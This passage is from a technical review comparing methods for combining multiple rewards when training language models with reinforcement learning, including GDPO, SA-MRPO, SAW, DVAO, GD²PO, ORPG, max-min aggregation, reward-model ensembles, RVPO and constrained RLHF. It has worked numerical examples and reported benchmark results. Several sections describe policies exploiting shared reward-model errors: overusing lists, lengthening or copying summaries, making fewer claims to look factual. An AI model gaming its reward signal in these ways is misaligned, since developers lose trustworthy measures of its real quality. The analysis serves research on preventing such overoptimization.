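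This can reverse the sign of a response's advantage. Suppose that, on a hard prompt in that batch, the policy writes one short wrong answer, two long correct answers and one long wrong answer, and that both rewards are pass/fail. The short wrong answer has a normalised advantage of +1.73 for length and −1 for correctness. GDPO adds these to get +0.73, so training reinforces a wrong answer. Under SA-MRPO the total is 1.73 · 0.05^γ − 0.55^γ, which is zero at

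γ* = ln(1.73 / 1) / ln(0.55 / 0.05) = 0.55 / 2.40 = 0.23.

With any larger γ, training makes the short wrong answer less likely. The γ needed for this is smaller when length is closer to its maximum.

Wang, Chen and colleagues compared SA-MRPO with GDPO on five mathematics tests, using a 7-billion-parameter model with three rewards and a 3-billion-parameter model with two or three. SA-MRPO was more accurate in 12 of the 15 comparisons. The largest gain was on AIME, where the larger model scored 16.5% with SA-MRPO and 11.5% with GDPO. SA-MRPO also produced more over-long responses in 10 of the 15 comparisons, but the rate never exceeded 1.7%. Each configuration was trained only once, so the individual differences are uncertain. The same applies to a separate comparison with DeepSeek-R1 7B, in which average accuracy rose from 22.8% to 26.6% and responses grew from 333 to 459 tokens.

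The method needs rewards with a known range, so it works with pass/fail checks but not with ordinary reward models. A developer could convert reward model scores to quantiles relative to SFT responses, as Balashankar and colleagues do, but an objective would then count as saturated once the policy outscored nearly all SFT responses on it, however much room for improvement remained. The opposite error occurs if the policy can't solve half of the problems, because correctness then never gets above 0.5 and keeps a high weight however long training continues.

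Discounting is also risky for safety. At γ = 1, a safety check with a 95% pass rate has a tenth of the weight of a check with a 50% pass rate.

*JudgePanel* (2026), a method for training a model to evaluate responses, uses a target score for each reward instead of a maximum. A reward's weight rises quickly while its score is below the target and falls slowly once the score is above it. A developer could set targets of 99.9% for safety and 80% for style. Lagrange multipliers adjust weights in a similar way in constrained training.

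### Weights based on variability

*SAW* and Jiang and colleagues use a reward's variation among recent responses, rather than its distance from its maximum, so the current policy is the reference. Their concern is that a nearly constant reward carries mostly noise, which separate normalisation magnifies. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the resulting error in the gradient. For a given amount of noise, the bound is inversely proportional to the reward's variance, so it grows 25-fold when that variance falls from 0.25 to 0.01.

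*SAW* weights each reward in proportion to its coefficient of variation over the batch. It can apply these weights to the raw rewards before GRPO's normalisation, or to the separately normalised rewards in GDPO. For a pass/fail reward with pass rate p, the coefficient is √((1 − p)/p), which falls towards zero as p approaches 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0.

In *SAW*'s tool-calling experiment, correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward was still low. Raising the weight on format at that point helped the model learn it sooner. But correctness scores could be negative, so *SAW* had to add a constant to them, which lowers their coefficient of variation. Some of the extra weight on format therefore came from this constant. Accuracy gains over GRPO and GDPO ranged from 0.1 to 1 percentage point.

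Jiang and colleagues' DVAO multiplies each normalised reward by its standard deviation within the group. This cancels GDPO's division by the same standard deviation, leaving

A = Σ w_k (r_k − mean(r_k)) / Σ w_k std(r_k).

Within a prompt, DVAO therefore balances the rewards exactly as GRPO does, and a reward with a larger scale still dominates. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, while DVAO divides by the weighted sum of the separate standard deviations, which is at least as large. This reduces the influence of prompts on which the objectives conflict. For two rewards with equal weighted standard deviations and a correlation of −0.8, DVAO's advantages are only 32% as large as GRPO's.

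Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models for correctness and brevity. Average accuracy at 4 billion parameters was 39.0% with GRPO on the summed rewards and 42.2% with DVAO; at 8 billion, it was 46.3% and 47.5%. Since both methods balance the rewards the same way within a prompt, DVAO's gains presumably came from weighting prompts differently or from smaller updates.

GDPO did far worse in these experiments. Its accuracy fell from the untrained models' 25.8% and 33.3% to 13.4% and 14.7%, while almost all its responses met the length limit. Adding the normalised rewards without GDPO's final normalisation over the batch gave 38.8% and 45.4%, so that step may have caused the collapse, perhaps by enlarging the few remaining advantages once most groups had identical scores. *GDPO*, however, reports that removing the step sometimes stopped training from converging.

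The methods differ most on objectives that the policy rarely achieves. The table shows how much weight each method gives to a normalised pass/fail reward, relative to one with a 50% pass rate. It assumes the same pass rate on every prompt.

| Pass rate | GDPO | SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | SAW | DVAO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1 | 1.62 | 4.36 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 1 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.44 |

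All three adaptive methods reduce the weight of an objective that is nearly satisfied, but for an objective with a 5% pass rate, *SAW* recommends ten times the weight that DVAO does. *SAW* treats rare successes as valuable information, while DVAO treats low variance as a weak signal whether the policy nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds.

### Discarding responses on which the rewards disagree

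Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, leave the weights alone and filter the responses. After normalising each reward within the group, their "hard" filter discards any response with a positive advantage on one reward and a negative advantage on another. The group's average score on each reward is therefore the reference, because it determines the signs. A softer filter keeps a response if

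|Σ w_k A_k| / Σ |w_k A_k| > τ,

where the left-hand side is the share of the total advantage left after positive and negative parts cancel. Both versions also multiply the prompt's update by the fraction of responses they keep.

The table shows how much these methods differ on the earlier group of four responses. It gives each response's total advantage, rescaled so that the long wrong answer gets −1.

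| Method | Short, wrong (one response) | Long, correct (two responses) | Long, wrong (one response) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPO | +0.46 | +0.27 | −1 |
| GDPO with conditioned length reward | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | −0.65 | +0.83 | −1 |
| SAW with GDPO | −0.57 | +0.79 | −1 |
| DVAO | +0.33 | +0.33 | −1 |
| GD²PO, hard filter | discarded | discarded | −1 |

GDPO reinforces the short wrong answer more than the correct ones, while DVAO reinforces them equally. The conditioned reward, SA-MRPO and *SAW* all favour the correct answers. GD²PO discards three of the four responses and updates the model only on the one that failed both objectives, so the update is a quarter of its usual strength.

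If a hostile prompt produces only helpful but harmful answers and harmless but unhelpful refusals, every response has advantages of opposite sign for helpfulness and harmlessness. The hard filter discards them all, so the model gets no training signal from that prompt about whether to refuse. The developer's weights, which should settle such conflicts, have no effect there.

Liu, Liu and colleagues nevertheless report improvements on both objectives. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores was 5.43 for GRPO, 5.60 for GDPO and 5.70 for GD²PO with its hard filter. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GD²PO beat GDPO by only 0.05. On tool calling with two rewards, GD²PO improved accuracy by 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points over the best alternative, but accuracy varied between runs by at least as much. With three rewards, the softer filter led to higher accuracy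 than the hard one, presumably because more rewards create more minor disagreements that the hard filter treats as conflicts.

### Comparisons of the adaptive methods

Wang, Chen and colleagues compared these methods on DeepSeek-R1 7B. Responses of up to 1,024 tokens earned the full length reward, which fell to zero at 2,048 tokens. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests, with two or three training runs per method.

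| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| DVAO | 40.0% | 508 |
| GD²PO | 39.5% | 478 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 856 |

The two methods that sharply reduce the weight of a saturated reward did best. The gap between them is about as large as the variation between runs, so it is unclear which is better. Even with SA-MRPO, the model's accuracy on AIME fell from 50.0% to 28.3%.

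Both methods also ended with lower length rewards than GDPO (about 0.92 versus 0.997). None of these comparisons includes GDPO with a smaller fixed weight on length, so it's unclear how much of the benefit comes from changing the weight during training. The weight sweep in *GDPO* suggests that a fixed weight would have to be quite small to make a difference.

Wang, Chen and colleagues also compared the methods under corrupted rewards, setting the length reward to zero for an arbitrary 10% or 30% of responses. At 10%, correctness changed by no more than 0.4 percentage points for any method. At 30%, it fell by 10.2 points with DVAO, 5.9 with GDPO, 2.3 with SAW, and, with SA-MRPO, 2.7 at γ = 0.25 and 2.1 at γ = 0.75. Training with uncorrupted rewards raised correctness by 10 to 12 points, so DVAO lost nearly all its gain. Each figure comes from a single run.

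The formulas predict roughly this order. Suppose 30% of answers are correct and every response would earn the full length reward without corruption. With 30% corruption, the length reward averages 0.7 and varies only through noise. The weight on this noise, relative to correctness, is 0.43 under *SAW*, 0.53 under SA-MRPO at γ = 0.75, 0.81 under SA-MRPO at γ = 0.25, and 1 under GDPO. It is usually above 1 under DVAO, because random corruption varies within every prompt while some prompts are always right or always wrong. An adaptive rule can give noise the weight meant for an objective that is still being learned, but the high average length reward limits this error for *SAW* and SA-MRPO.

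### Equal advantages and unequal gradients

Even if two objectives have advantages of the same size, one can change the model much more than the other. An objective's policy gradient is the average, over responses, of its advantage times the gradient of the response's log probability. If 100 prompts each contribute a gradient of length 1, the average has length 1 when the gradients all point in the same direction, but 0.1 when they are at right angles to one another.

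An objective may be easy partly because it requires similar changes to the model on every prompt. This is probably true of stopping sooner, whereas solving different problems requires different changes. The length gradients then add up across prompts while the correctness gradients largely don't, even though normalisation has given both rewards the same variance.

Some methods balance the gradients directly. Lu and Jiang describe a version of GRPO that uses GradNorm, a method from multi-task learning. GradNorm adjusts each objective's weight until its weighted gradient reaches a target length, which depends on how far the objective's loss has moved from its initial value. The loss is a doubtful measure of progress in GRPO because group-normalised advantages average to zero whether or not the policy is improving.

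*MARBLE* (2026), a method for diffusion models, scales every reward's gradient to length 1. It then finds the shortest weighted average of these gradients and rescales it to a typical length. For two rewards, the shortest weighted average is the equal-weight average. Because scaling removes all differences in gradient size, a saturated objective with a tiny, noisy gradient has as much influence as any other, a weakness shared by group normalisation.

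*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the sizes only partly. It computes a separate gradient for each of two rewards, with lengths n₁ and n₂ and unit directions u₁ and u₂, and then compares the directions.

If the angle between the gradients g₁ and g₂ is at most 90 degrees, ORPG forms a reference direction, √n₁ · u₁ + √n₂ · u₂, where n is each gradient's length and u is its direction. It scales this reference to the length of the plain sum g₁ + g₂, mixes it into that sum with a share of 0.25 times the cosine of the angle, and then restores the original length. Suppose the gradients have lengths 9 and 1 and the cosine is 0.5. The reference combines their directions in a ratio of 3 to 1 and makes up 12.5% of the mixture. This changes the ratio from 9 to 1 to about 7.4 to 1, so the adjustment at each step is modest.

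If the angle between the two gradients is more than 90 degrees, each has a component that opposes the other. When both objectives have equal priority, ORPG removes these components and adds the results. When one objective has priority, ORPG leaves its gradient intact and removes only the opposing component of the other. For example, suppose the correctness gradient is (2, 0) and the length gradient is (−1, 1). Their sum is (1, 1), which halves progress on correctness. Giving priority to correctness changes the length gradient to (0, 1), and the sum becomes (2, 1).

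Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B in two separate setups, one for helpfulness and safety and the other for mathematics with a 4,000-token target. The table shows averages over three training runs. "Plain sum" adds the separate gradients without adjustment. Mathematics responses could use up to 8,192 tokens, and the original model scored 65.52% with an average of 3,165 tokens.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mathematics accuracy | Average tokens |
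| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 5.11 | 6.41 | 60.69% | 1,568 |
| GDPO | 5.17 | 6.44 | 59.35% | 1,392 |
| GD²PO | 5.17 | 6.46 | 60.26% | 1,456 |
| Plain sum | 5.19 | 6.70 | 66.04% | 2,400 |
| ORPG | 5.59 | 6.90 | 66.66% | 2,554 |

GDPO was slightly better than GRPO on helpfulness and safety. In mathematics, it was 1.3 percentage points less accurate and produced shorter responses, which suggests that separate normalisation gave the easy length reward more influence. *GDPO* had reported higher accuracy with GDPO than with GRPO on a similar task, so the effect evidently depends on the model or the training settings.

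On helpfulness and safety, most of ORPG's gain over the plain sum came from adjusting gradients that already agreed. Helpfulness fell to 5.21 without that adjustment, but was 5.56 without only the conflict rule. These effects are large for such a small change to each update. The same reward models scored both training and test outputs, and there was no KL penalty, so some of the improvement may come from exploiting those models' errors. Fang and colleagues compared the policies after 100 steps, when they may not have moved equally far from the original model.

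The results also raise doubts about GD²PO's explanation of why training is inefficient. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that individual responses received opposite signs for helpfulness and harmlessness throughout training. On similar data, Fang and colleagues found no conflicts between the overall gradients in the plain-sum runs, and ORPG's conflict rule applied in only 6.5% of updates. Disagreements over single responses can evidently average out over a batch, so there may be little need to discard those responses.

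In mathematics, the plain sum was 6.7 percentage points more accurate than GDPO, and ORPG's adjustments added only 0.6. Much of the gain over GDPO probably comes from calculating the length advantage only among correct responses, as both the plain sum and ORPG did. This is another form of conditioning, and it allowed longer responses. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, ORPG's accuracy was 47.0% and GDPO's was 51.9%. On a combined measure of accuracy and length, the plain sum scored 0.524 and ORPG 0.523.

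Separate gradients also slow training. *SAW* found that another gradient-based weighting method made each training step 2.6 to 2.9 times as long, while SAW's own weights added less than 3%. Testing GDPO with the length advantage restricted to correct answers would show whether the mathematics gains need separate gradients, but Fang and colleagues did not run this test.

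## Ensembles and worst-case aggregation, where offsets matter

All the methods so far add the objectives together at some point, so a very good score on one can make up for a bad score on another. Some developers instead train the policy to raise the lowest of several rewards, to protect the worst-served objective. The arbitrary offsets in each reward model's scores, which cancel in a weighted sum, can then determine which reward the policy is trained to raise.

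### How an offset chooses the weights

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use a minimum for groups of people who disagree. In one of their experiments, a majority wants positive film reviews and a minority wants short ones. A single reward model fitted to everyone averages the groups' preferences in proportion to their size, and a policy trained on it wrote positive reviews but ignored length. They prove a lower bound on how badly such a policy serves a group, and the bound grows as the group's share of the population shrinks. Their own method learns one reward model per group, then looks for the policy that maximises

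min_k E[r_k(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, which the reference policy gives equally often, and β is 1. Two reward models score them as follows.

| | Response A | Response B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r₁ | 4 | 0 |
| r₂ | 0 | 1 |

The equal-weight average favours A by 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 points, so the optimal policy gives A with probability 0.82.

A policy that gives A with probability p has an average reward of 4p under r₁ and 1 − p under r₂. Max-min uses the lower average, which is r₂'s whenever p is above 0.2. Maximising r₂ alone gives p = 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27, which is above 0.2, so this is also the max-min solution and r₁ has no influence on it.

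Subtracting 3 from both of r₁'s scores doesn't change the preferences it implies, but the averages become 4p − 3 and 1 − p, which are equal at p = 0.8. Training raises p below that point, where r₁'s average is lower, and reduces p above it, where r₂'s average is lower, so the policy settles at p = 0.8.

The offset in effect determines the weights. *MPO* shows that max-min gives the same policy as a weighted sum whose weights minimize the best achievable value. If r₁ has weight λ and r₂ has weight 1 − λ, the log odds of A are 5λ − 1. Max-min on the raw scores corresponds to λ = 0, and on the shifted scores to λ = 0.48. A developer who uses max-min to avoid choosing weights therefore still gets weights that depend on the arbitrary zero points of the two rewards.

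This objective averages each reward over all prompts before taking the minimum, so only the average offset matters. Subtracting one constant per reward model is enough to correct it, and the obvious constant is the reward's average under the reference policy. In the example, this subtraction gives scores of (2, −2) and (−0.5, 0.5), and A's probability stays at 0.50 because any change would push one reward below its reference average. Some methods instead subtract each reward's lowest score for the prompt. Both lowest scores in the example are already 0, so A's probability would still be 0.27.

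Reward ensembles usually take the minimum separately for each response, so the offset on every prompt matters. With the raw scores, the lowest reward is 0 for both responses, and A's probability stays at 0.50. Subtracting 3 from r₁ changes the lowest rewards to 0 for A and −3 for B, which raises A's probability to 0.95.

A median has the same problem. If a third reward model scores A at 0 and B at 2, the median raw scores are 0 for A and 1 for B, and A's probability is 0.27. Adding 5 to both of r₂'s scores changes the medians to 4 and 2 and raises A's probability to 0.88.

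### Measuring each objective from its own best policy

*MPO* corrects the offsets by replacing each reward with

r_k(x, y) − β log E_ref[exp(r_k(x, y)/β)].

To see what this does, let π_k be the policy that maximises r_k alone with the same KL penalty. From the exact solution, r_k equals β log(π_k/π_ref) plus β log Z_k, where Z_k is the average of exp(r_k/β) over reference responses. The normaliser subtracts exactly that second term and leaves β log(π_k/π_ref). Objective k's part of the max-min problem then becomes

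E_π[β log(π_k/π_ref)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −β · KL(π ‖ π_k).

Max-min on the normalised rewards therefore finds the policy whose largest KL divergence to any of the single-objective policies is as small as possible.

The quantity β · KL(π ‖ π_k) is also the value, measured as reward minus the KL penalty, that objective k loses because the policy is shared. Chakraborty and colleagues call this loss the alignment gap and use it to measure the harm from using a single reward model, although their training objective compares the rewards themselves.

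In the example, the normaliser subtracts 3.33 from r₁ and 0.62 from r₂. The averages are then 4p − 3.33 and 0.38 − p, which are equal at p = 0.74. Both objectives then have a gap of 0.48, whereas max-min on the raw scores left r₂ with no gap and r₁ with a gap of 2.36.

The proof in *MPO* shows that the ranges of the normalised rewards overlap, so one reward can't be below another on every response. This is weaker than the paper's claim that the normaliser puts rewards on a shared scale, because subtracting the normaliser doesn't change the differences between responses. If r₁ were (1, 0) instead of (4, 0), the two objectives would mirror each other and A would have a probability of 0.50, but if r₁ were (40, 0), the probability would be 0.97.

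For two Gaussian rewards, the normaliser turns max-min back into the equal-weight sum. The single-objective policies π₁ and π₂ are shifted copies of the reference distribution, and the policy with the smallest maximum divergence lies halfway between them, regardless of the rewards' spreads or correlation. The table gives the gains, in standard deviations at a KL divergence of 2 nats, for the earlier case of uncorrelated rewards with spreads of 1 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness.

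| Normalisation before max-min | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *MPO* normaliser | +0.39 | +1.96 |
| Subtract the reference mean | +1.96 | +0.39 |
| Subtract the reference mean, divide by within-prompt spread | +1.41 | +1.41 |

Subtracting only the mean makes the reward with the smaller scale dominate the minimum, the reverse of a sum, where the reward with the larger scale dominates. Max-min then equalises the gains in raw points, and helpfulness has to rise by five times as many standard deviations to gain the same number of points. Only the method in the last row removes the effect of scale.

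### Mixing policies that already exist

Once a developer has trained one policy per objective, solving the normalised problem requires no further reinforcement learning, only a search for the K weights. The optimal policy is proportional to π₁^λ₁ · … · π_K^λ_K, the same weighted geometric mean that several KL anchors produce. The search starts from equal weights and estimates its gradients from reference responses. At each step it shifts weight towards the objectives whose own policies assign low probability to the mixture's responses, since these have the largest gaps.

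*MPO* first tests this on film reviews with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using one policy trained for positive sentiment and one for brevity. The search gave the sentiment policy a weight of 0.386, and the resulting mixture had a better worst-case value than mixtures at six evenly spaced weights. A policy trained on the pooled comparisons failed to produce positive reviews, whereas the single reward in Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment neglected brevity. Which objective a pooled reward neglects evidently depends on the data.

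A larger experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B combined helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with the reference model's, and the table gives the lowest of the three win rates.

| Method | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the three models' parameters | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF with z-scored rewards | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| *MPO* | 46.3% | 53.1% |

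With the weaker penalty, even the best method lost to the reference model on helpfulness more often than it won. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the normaliser, because MaxMin-RLHF used public reward models and reinforcement learning, while the mixture used policies trained directly on preference comparisons.

At β = 0.1, the search gave the humour policy almost no weight because the harmlessness policy already had a high humour reward. In comparisons judged by GPT, however, the harmlessness policy won only 46.3% on humour, while the mixture won 54.1%. At β = 0.5, the mixture's average rewards were 0.05, 0.18 and 0.19 standard deviations above the reference model's for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Leaving out any one of the three policies pushed the reward it was trained on below the reference average, so each was contributing. The gains are small and uneven, as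 we might expect from a method that limits the largest gap and doesn't try to equalise standardised gains. The method also has to keep every single-objective policy in memory.

### Between a sum and a minimum

A developer may want something less extreme than a minimum. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, use the p-norm from social choice theory,

(Σ α_k r_k^p)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1 and weights α_k that add up to one.

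At p = 1 this is a weighted sum, and as p falls towards −∞ it approaches the minimum. For values of p in between, an extra point on an objective raises the aggregate more when that objective's score is low.

The formula needs non-negative rewards, so the zero point matters again. With p = 0.5 and equal weights, the raw scores in the two-response example combine to 1 for A and 0.25 for B, which gives A a probability of 0.68. If we add 10 to every score, that probability rises to 0.81, almost the same as under the plain average. A large offset makes the differences between objectives small relative to the scores themselves, so the p-norm behaves like a sum. Xiong and Singh fix the offsets in their theory by assuming that every reward has the same average C under a known base policy. This aligns the objectives, but C still determines how far the method departs from a weighted sum.

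Their algorithm works with average rewards, each reduced by the KL penalty, and defines a target set of acceptable combinations. At each step it finds the nearest point in the set, uses the direction to that point as the weights of an ordinary sum, and mixes single-objective policies with those weights. They ran seven steps with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. For harmlessness and helpfulness with equal α, the final distance to the target was 0.015, compared with 0.078 and 0.103 for two methods that use fixed weights. Training directly on the p-norm, with negative rewards set to zero, ended 1.314 away. Setting negative rewards to zero removes all differences among responses below the cut-off, and a badly placed offset can put most responses there.

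The paper also compares its method with MaxMin-RLHF, using p = −∞. On harmlessness and helpfulness, the lower of the two rewards was 0.034 for the paper's method and −0.135 for MaxMin-RLHF. On harmlessness and humour, MaxMin-RLHF was slightly ahead, at 1.146 against 1.097, although the paper describes its own results as better.

### Ensembles of reward models for one objective

Minimums and medians are also common when several reward models measure the same quality. The aim then is to catch errors, because if one model mistakenly gives a bad response a high score, the others may not.

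Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, deal with the offsets by adding a penalty while training each reward model,

η · (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))², with η = 0.01,

which pushes the two scores in every comparison to add up to zero. (The paper prints the term with a plus sign in an objective to maximise, but describes it as pulling the sum towards zero.) The comparison data acts as the reference policy here, since the midpoint of each pair becomes the zero point for that prompt. The penalty doesn't align the models' scales, although models trained on the same data in the same way should have similar ones.

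Centring the two-response example gives (2, −2) and (−0.5, 0.5). The lowest rewards are then −0.5 for A and −2 for B, and A's probability is 0.82, the same as under the average. The probabilities would match for any two centred models, because each model's scores for the pair are equal in size and opposite in sign, so the models' scores differ by the same amount on both responses. A cautious rule can only make a difference on new responses, which it is meant for, because the models' scores may differ more on one of them than on another.

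Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times with different random seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue, and summarising news without factual errors. They trained the factuality models on labels for single responses, and these models needed no centring.

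Each ensemble had five reward models, which differed either in pretraining or only in fine-tuning. The table gives results for the ensembles with different pretraining. For each prompt, the policy draws 64 summaries or 32 dialogue responses and keeps the one with the highest combined score. Each figure is the share of prompts on which a larger reward model scored that response higher than an ordinary SFT response.

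| Combined score | Summaries, 220M | Summaries, 3B | Dialogue, 220M | Dialogue, 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 72.7% | 77.9% |
| Mean | 72.1% | 90.0% | 75.2% | 81.6% |
| Median | 71.5% | 88.9% | 74.9% | 79.8% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% | 74.8% | 79.7% |
| Minimum | 72.7% | 88.3% | 74.1% | 79.2% |

The minimum beat a single model in every column but was the worst ensemble rule in three of the four. It did relatively well only with small models on summaries, perhaps because those models' scores are noisier and caution helps more. The differences between rules are small. Varying the pretraining mattered about as much, since the mean of 3-billion-parameter models that differed only in fine-tuning reached 87.3% on summaries. Two models of that size chose the same best summary out of 16 only 40% of the time when their pretraining differed,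 compared with 57% when it was the same.

No aggregation rule helps when all the members of an ensemble make the same mistake. After reinforcement learning with the dialogue ensemble, about half of all responses contained lists, compared with about 8% in the comparison data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because making fewer claims leaves less room for error. Every member gave higher scores for these changes, so the lowest score rose along with the mean.

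Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, are more optimistic. They combined the scores of five reward models in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement and corrupted 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, the mean eventually led to worse choices, while the minimum and the variance penalty did not. With PPO, those two rules also needed a KL penalty to prevent overoptimization, but a coefficient of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

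The conclusions probably differ because the testing methods differ. A simulated judge can't reveal an error it shares with the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues instead used human comparisons and searched the outputs for specific exploits.

Coste and colleagues do not describe centring the scores. Their reward models shared a pretrained model and training data, differing only in the initial output layer and the order of the data, so their offsets may have been similar. If the offsets were dissimilar, the variance penalty would also fail. In the two-response example with λ = 0.5, A has a probability of 0.41 under the raw scores and 0.97 after 3 is subtracted from r₁.

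### Penalising variance between objectives

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, apply a similar penalty to rewards for different objectives. For an ensemble, disagreement suggests that some model is wrong. Here it means that a response does well on one objective and badly on another. The log-sigmoid sum also favours balanced responses, but it measures each reward from a reference response, while RVPO uses the current policy's samples. It normalises each reward within the group, as GDPO does, and then combines the z-scores Z_k of a response with a soft minimum,

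A = −(1/c) · log((1/K) Σ exp(−c Z_k)).

When the risk coefficient c is near zero, this is the mean of the z-scores, as in GDPO. For small c, it is approximately the mean minus c/2 times the variance between objectives. As c grows, it approaches the lowest z-score. Each objective's share of the update is proportional to exp(−c Z_k), so a response's weakest objective gets the largest share.

In the earlier group, GDPO gave relative advantages of +0.46 to the short wrong answer, +0.27 to each of the two long correct ones and −1 to the long wrong one. With c = 2, RVPO gives −0.47, +0.74 and −1, measured from the group's average, so brevity no longer makes up for a wrong answer. The result is much the same as that of discounting a saturated length reward, but RVPO doesn't require the reward's maximum.

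Group normalisation can also make directly conflicting rewards cancel out. If a group contains A and B equally often, each reward in the two-response example becomes +1 for the response it favours and −1 for the other. A and B then get the same advantage at every value of c, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

Montero and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models on medical questions, each with 5 to 17 criteria that GPT-4o mini marked as met or unmet. They raised c from 0.5 to 2 during training and tested the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with detailed scoring criteria. The table shows averages over five runs of the 14-billion-parameter model.

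| Training signal | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO, weighted sum of criteria | 0.232 | 0.039 |
| GRPO, one overall score from the judge | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| GDPO | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Lowest z-score | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.222 | 0.153 |
| RVPO | 0.254 | 0.217 |

The best checkpoints of RVPO, the hard minimum and the overall score differ by less than the variation between RVPO's runs. RVPO's clearer advantage is that its score fell less by the end of training, though this was not consistent across model sizes. At 7 billion parameters, GRPO with an overall score finished at 0.160 and RVPO at 0.152, while the hard minimum fell to 0.041. On tool calling, with only two rewards, RVPO learned the required format sooner than GDPO but was no more accurate.

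Part of RVPO's advantage over GDPO may come from the loss of criterion weights. The training data marks some criteria as essential and others as optional, with weights such as 1 and 0.3. Z-scoring cancels any weights applied beforehand, so neither GDPO nor RVPO used them. In a single run at 7 billion parameters, applying the weights after normalisation raised GDPO's final score from 0.026 to 0.213, slightly above RVPO's 0.204. The same change made RVPO worse, possibly because a small weight pulls a good z-score towards zero, which can make an optional criterion the lowest-scoring one.

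Taking the minimum also pulls training towards unreliable rewards. In another test, Montero and colleagues flipped half the labels on one criterion at random, so it carried no information. The hard minimum still gave that criterion 2.1 times an equal share of the weight, compared with 1.2 times under RVPO. HealthBench scores hardly changed, but only one of several criteria was corrupted, and a noisy reward could do more damage when there are only two or three.

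Z-scores within a group show only which responses are better than the policy's current average, whichever rule combines them. If every response to a hostile prompt gives about the same dangerous detail, their harmlessness scores centre on zero, just as they would if every response were safe. A soft minimum over these scores therefore favours the more balanced of the available responses, but it can't keep any objective above an acceptable level.

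## Constraints with thresholds set relative to a reference

To keep an objective above an acceptable level, a developer can turn it into a constraint. Constrained RLHF maximises one reward, r₀, and requires each of the others to reach a threshold b_k on average:

maximise E[r₀] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[r_k] ≥ b_k for every k.

For instance, a developer might maximise helpfulness on the condition that average harmlessness stays at or above the SFT policy's level. The developer then has to choose thresholds instead of weights.

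### Multipliers as weights that training adjusts

The usual method combines the reward and the constraints into a single function, the *Lagrangian*:

E[r₀] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + Σ λ_k (E[r_k] − b_k).

Each λ_k is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a number that can't be negative. Training changes the policy to raise the Lagrangian and changes the multipliers to lower it. With a step size α, the second change is

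λ_k ← max(0, λ_k + α (b_k − E[r_k])).

A multiplier therefore grows while its reward is below the threshold and shrinks while the reward is above it. For any given multipliers, the thresholds only subtract a constant from the objective, so the best policy is the one for the weighted sum r₀ + Σ λ_k r_k. Many ordinary RLHF runs already contain one multiplier. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that the KL coefficient acts as one whenever training raises it when the divergence is above a target and lowers it when the divergence is below.

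Suppose we multiply a harmlessness reward and its threshold by 10. The same policies satisfy the constraint, so the optimal policy stays the same and the Lagrange multiplier is a tenth as large. Adding the same constant to both changes neither. A constraint therefore avoids the problem of rewards having different spreads, such as 1 and 5, without requiring us to measure the spreads.

This holds for the optimum, but not always for training. Under the update rule above, multiplying the reward by 10 makes the multiplier's steps ten times as large and the required multiplier a tenth as large, so the multiplier adapts 100 times as fast relative to its size. *Safe RLHF* instead adds the violation times α λ_k to the logarithm of λ_k. If the developer rescales the starting multiplier along with the reward, that product stays the same, so the multiplier's relative pace doesn't depend on the reward's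 scale.

A threshold set relative to a reference policy depends on which reference is chosen. Suppose the developer requires the average harmlessness score to be 5 points above the SFT policy's, and the within-prompt standard deviation of harmlessness scores is also 5 points. The required gain is then one standard deviation. If retraining the harmlessness model doubles the standard deviation and the developer keeps the 5-point requirement, the required gain falls to half a standard deviation.

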